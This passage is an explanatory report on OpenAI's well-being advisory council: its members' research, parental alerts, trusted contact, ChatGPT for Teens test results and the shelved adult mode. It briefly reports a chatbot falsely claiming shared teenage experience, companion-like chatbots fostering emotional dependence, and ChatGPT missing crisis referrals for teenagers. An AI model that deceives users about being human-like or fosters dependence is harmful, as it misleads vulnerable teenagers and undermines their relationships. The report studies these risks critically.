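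At first, clinic staff called people on the waiting list for ordinary therapy and offered them the digital program, which they could try without losing their place in line. Very few accepted, and many were annoyed at being offered something other than what their doctor had recommended. Recruitment improved once primary care doctors proposed the program themselves. Johansen also found that patients wanted someone to listen, and that exercises on a phone were "just not enough".

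For wider evidence on human support, she cited a meta-analysis of depression app trials in which 11% of participants dropped out when they had human feedback and 33% when they had no human contact. In another analysis, of 100,000 app users, median participation was 40 days longer among people whose clinician had recommended taking part. Both results fit Mohr's model but don't prove it, because people weren't randomly assigned to receive the support. Patients referred by a clinician may be more ill, or more determined, than people who find an app themselves.

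The evidence from Johansen's own clinic is weaker. She reported good feedback and good outcomes but showed the scores of only one patient. His depression eased from moderate to mild, worsened while he was traveling for several weeks, and eased again when he returned. She took this as a sign that the app was helping, but he had gone without both the app and his therapy sessions during the trip, so the scores can't show which one he needed. The clinic's work is best seen as careful practice that draws on other people's trials.

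Stanford Medicine's *Digital Mental Health Clinic* states that the clinic cannot see patients with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis, bipolar disorder or several other conditions. These limits matter for OpenAI because ChatGPT has no intake appointment at which to send such people elsewhere.

Johansen has also worked to bring clinicians and designers together. She directed clinical innovation at Brainstorm, a Stanford laboratory for mental health technology, and created a training program in technology-based care, according to Stanford HAI's *Sara Johansen*, a profile from her residency. According to Stanford Brainstorm's *Nina Vasan*, the laboratory's experts created a "Social Media Safety Plan" for users of all ages. The plan is the closest thing to social media advice associated with Johansen, but it is the laboratory's work and may not represent her views.

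She is clearer about how companies market apps. In a study she cited of 73 top-ranked mental health apps, companies claimed that 64% were effective but referred to published research for only one. She warned that many apps are based on a proven therapy without any proof that the app itself works. The same warning applies to a chatbot that can explain CBT fluently.

### Cerioli's limits for teenagers' chatbots

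Cerioli, who publishes as Mathilde Neugnot-Cerioli, is the only one of the four who mainly studies how AI may affect children. Her first long review, *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (2024, with Muss Laurenty), started from the fact that surroundings shape the brain over roughly its first 25 years, and concluded that AI will change those surroundings for better and worse. Her second, *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), focuses on 13- to 18-year-olds and chatbots that seem human.

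Its central idea is that teenagers need friction. A friend who takes offense, disagrees or refuses to forgive gives a teenager unexpected feedback, which leads her to revise her beliefs or behavior. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees may deprive her of that practice. Cerioli made the same point to parents in Pixel Parenting's *Why Kids Bond With an AI Companion, and How to Approach It* (2026).

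Her best evidence on thinking is a field experiment with high school mathematics students. Those with an AI tutor did better while practicing, but once the researchers took it away, students who had used an ordinary chat interface did worse. A version that gave hints instead of doing the work reduced the harm. Her evidence on attachment comes mostly from surveys. In one British survey, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said using a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or certain health conditions.

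To turn these concerns into rules, Cerioli's team held a two-day workshop with researchers, children's groups and technology companies. In one exercise, participants compared two chatbot replies to a teenager who reported a fight with a jealous best friend. Both replies gave much the same advice about staying calm and setting boundaries. The first suggested talking to a trusted adult and added nothing personal. In the second, the chatbot claimed to have gone through the same thing at that age and asked the teenager to tell it what the friend said next. Participants considered the second reply riskier, although a filter that checked only for bad advice would pass both.

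The participants agreed on seven limits for chatbots used by anyone under 18. Such a chatbot should not:

- engage in sexual or romantic role play
- encourage a teenager to rely on it too much or to think that only it understands her
- leave any doubt that it is not human
- agree with everything by default
- give bold advice when it knows little about the situation
- handle self-harm and similar subjects without a clear route to human help
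- use wording or design that discourages a teenager from leaving.

They could not agree on how warm a chatbot should sound, or whether it may use phrases like "I want to help". They also left open whether the rules should cover general-purpose chatbots that teenagers use in private. This may be the most important question for OpenAI, since teenagers in the American and British surveys used ChatGPT more than any other chatbot.

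Cerioli acknowledges that the limits rest on expert judgment, not proof of long-term effects. Direct evidence is scarce, especially on attachment. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes a review by Bickham's colleagues at the Digital Wellness Lab, who examined more than 30 reports and policy papers. Only 5.26% of these dealt with AI's effects on relationships and attachment, which would be two out of 38. Cerioli argues that waiting for long-term studies would leave teenagers unprotected while companies keep changing their products. That is persuasive for the ban on romantic role play, because teenagers would lose little if the experts are wrong. It is less persuasive for limits on warmth, because a friendly tone may lead a lonely teenager to ask for help.

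Cerioli has discussed this subject at OpenAI's public events. On October 5, 2026, she sat on an OpenAI Forum panel about teenagers and AI with Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, and two others. Langreo (2026) reports in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* that the panelists proposed incentives for companies to build responsible products. According to OpenAI's summary of another Forum panel that included Cerioli, the panelists collectively called for safety by design, age checks and teaching children to use AI responsibly instead of simply restricting it.

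### From purpose-built apps to ChatGPT

A trial of IntelliCare or Personal Zen provides little evidence about ChatGPT. Each app does one thing, and the researchers chose who used it and for how long. A ChatGPT user may ask for help with an essay, then describe a panic attack, then talk until 3 a.m. ChatGPT also changes faster than researchers can study it. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026) warns that updates quickly outdate safety findings about general chatbots, and that companies hold most of the conversation data that outside researchers would need. It also finds that many purpose-built AI tools lack rigorous trials.

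Mohr has spent years trying to get people to keep using apps that might help them, while Cerioli worries about teenagers who can't stop using a chatbot. More use is a sensible goal for a 12-week course of treatment, but more use of ChatGPT could mean either that someone is getting help or that she is avoiding her friends.

Experiments on chatbots themselves are more informative. In a four-week experiment that Cerioli cites, researchers varied how much an AI behaved like a companion, and people who used the more companionable versions became more attached. In another, people who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. The first result supports her concern about design, because the researchers controlled the AI's behavior. The second is weaker evidence, since lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Both studies were of adults, and Cerioli cautions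 that such findings do not automatically apply to teenagers.

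## What the members advised OpenAI, and their ties to industry

The members' research suggests what they might tell OpenAI, but the public has little information about what they have told it. Most of that information comes from OpenAI, which describes their help in general terms. The Wall Street Journal revealed the one known disagreement, which was over erotic conversations.

### Parental controls and trusted contact

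OpenAI's most specific account of the members' advice concerns the parental controls it released in September 2025. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can change some settings and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI wrote that it had consulted "individual members" about which controls to build first and how to notify parents. Their feedback shaped the tone of the alerts, which OpenAI wanted to feel caring and respectful to both the teenager and the family. OpenAI did not name these members or give an example of wording they changed. They gave this advice as individuals, before the council's first session.

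OpenAI has described the council's role in the trusted contact feature less specifically. In February 2026, it wrote that it was "working closely" with its physician network and the council's experts on the feature. When it launched the feature on May 7, it wrote in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) only that both groups had informed the work.

The feature lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to have this done within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

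OpenAI quoted only one council member at the launch, Munmun De Choudhury. She said she was "encouraged" by the feature and described it as a step toward human empowerment. Her support carries some weight because she has studied how supportive comments affect the risk of suicidal thoughts. But she did not say what she had advised or whether OpenAI had changed anything as a result.

### ChatGPT for Teens

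On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of study tools and protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company credited "guidance from experts" for the principles behind the protections but did not mention the council.

Some of the rules resemble the limits that Mathilde Cerioli's workshop proposed. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Cerioli may have influenced these rules, but other specialists in adolescence could easily have suggested them too.

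Seven weeks later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. Its testers had tried more than 4,000 prompts, running the same ones before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play. But after the launch, it missed more than one in four cases in which the testers thought it should have directed a teenager to crisis help.

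The parental alerts, on which council members had advised, also did badly. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The institute inferred that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI disputed this, telling Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Both explanations fit the results, because the older accounts had both a long history and plenty of time to link. Testers could tell which explanation is right by leaving a newly linked account unused for several days and then mentioning suicide for the first time. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent may go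 several hours without a protection that seems to be on.

The company's reply about crisis help is less convincing. It said its own, larger data show ChatGPT displaying hotline information to under-18s more often during the period, but this doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails to display it to someone who needs it.

Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute says it has complete editorial independence.

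The rating is weak evidence about the quality of the council's advice. The members are only known to have helped with the order of the work and the tone of the alerts, and the tone makes no difference if a parent never receives the alert.

The institute also found that ChatGPT may not move teenagers who register as adults to its teen version. Testers told ChatGPT over many days that they were 13, and it never switched their accounts. OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals to estimate age, that this can take up to two weeks, and that users have some extra protection in the meantime. The difficulty of telling teenagers from adults had already caused problems for adult mode, OpenAI's plan to allow erotic text conversations with verified adults.

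### The dispute over adult mode

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan on X on October 14, 2025, hours after the company presented the council. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax most restrictions, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI first scheduled the launch for December.

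The council had met only once, so its members had had little chance to discuss this as a group, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*. Altman's post also surprised many OpenAI staff.

After critics including the billionaire Mark Cuban objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the plan to R-rated films, which only adults may watch. He also promised that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis.

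OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the members objected unanimously, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives their number as eight. They warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the mode. One member, unnamed in the press accounts, mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company had already told the council it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

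The concern about dependence was reasonable but rested on indirect evidence. The four-week experiment on companion-like AI makes it plausible that erotic chats would deepen attachment, but nobody had shown this in a long study of such chats.

Errors in OpenAI's age prediction system supported the members' concern about minors. At one point, the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, the Journal reported. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week, though many of those 12 million would never ask for erotica. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The company could reduce this error by treating users as minors whenever their age is uncertain, but it would then wrongly restrict more adults or have to ask them for proof of age.

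In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. On March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company told the newspaper that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. In September 2026, the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

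### How much the council can take credit for

OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the January objection, and in March the Journal reported that the company hoped to launch it in about a month.

Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, also raised concerns about adult mode and lost her job soon afterward. According to TechRadar, OpenAI says it dismissed her over an unrelated allegation, which she denies. Other employees doubted that the project fitted the company's mission.

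Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that this objection may have been decisive. Separately, engineers found that models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, which were hard to filter out.

OpenAI was also retreating from other consumer products and turning toward tools for business. It announced the end of Sora in the same week that it shelved adult mode. It might have dropped adult mode, a risky feature with little commercial promise, whatever its advisers thought. OpenAI had discussed scrapping adult mode entirely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

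The council probably helped to stop adult mode, though the plan was in serious trouble for other reasons too. The best evidence of the council's influence is that OpenAI said it needed research on emotional attachment before going ahead, and this was one of the members' two objections. OpenAI also shelved adult mode soon after the Journal made the members' unanimous objection public, when a launch would have meant openly overruling its own experts on well-being.

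### Members' interests and pay

Andrew Przybylski has published the fullest declaration of industry ties. On his Oxford Internet Institute page, he lists his membership of OpenAI's council and of a Google advisory group on young people and technology, and states that he donates any profits to charity. The page still describes him as a council member, although OpenAI no longer lists him.

British public funders support Przybylski's current research. His earlier funders included charities and the University of Oxford. From 2022 to 2024 he was a scientific adviser to the Sync Digital Wellbeing program. He has used play records from game companies in his research, but is now working on a way for players to donate their data directly, so that researchers don't have to depend on the industry.

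Tracy Dennis-Tiwary has a more direct commercial interest through Arcade Therapeutics, which she co-founded. If ChatGPT became a popular way to deal with anxiety, it could compete with the company's games or send customers to them. OpenAI names the company in its description of her, so the interest is public.

OpenAI lists only university and hospital posts for David Mohr and David Bickham. It doesn't say whether Mohr has a stake in any company or who funds Bickham's Digital Wellness Lab. Both facts would help readers judge their independence, since Mohr develops mental health apps and the lab comments on the conduct of technology companies.

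De Choudhury did postdoctoral research at Microsoft, which later became a major investor in OpenAI. According to the online biography *Munmun De Choudhury*, she had moved to Georgia Tech by 2014, before OpenAI existed. This tie matters much less than Sara Johansen's, because Johansen now works for OpenAI.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether it pays the members, how long they serve, how it can remove them, or whether they must keep what they learn confidential. Przybylski has promised to donate any profits, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI pays him, because the promise would apply equally to other work.

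### Whether such a council can be independent

OpenAI chooses the members, decides what to show them and may ignore their advice. The obvious criticism is that this arrangement helps the company's credibility more than it restrains the company. OpenAI published De Choudhury's praise for trusted contact, while the public learned of the objection to adult mode from a newspaper. Someone who read only OpenAI's posts about the council could reasonably think its members had supported everything they saw.

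Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, raised a related complaint on the day ChatGPT for Teens came out. She argued that nobody can hold OpenAI to its word if the company polices itself, according to *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026).

A defender of the council can point to the adult mode dispute. Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, but according to the Journal, every member opposed it. The members also heard about the plan before its release, when OpenAI could still change it easily. Common Sense Media had to test a finished product from outside and then argue with OpenAI about how long accounts take to link, a question an adviser could have asked the engineers.

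This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the members are too compliant, but it doesn't give them any power. If OpenAI overrules them, they can resign or complain in public, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from explaining why. OpenAI could answer much of the objection by publishing the terms of membership, the council's advice on each major product, and its reasons for rejecting any of that advice.
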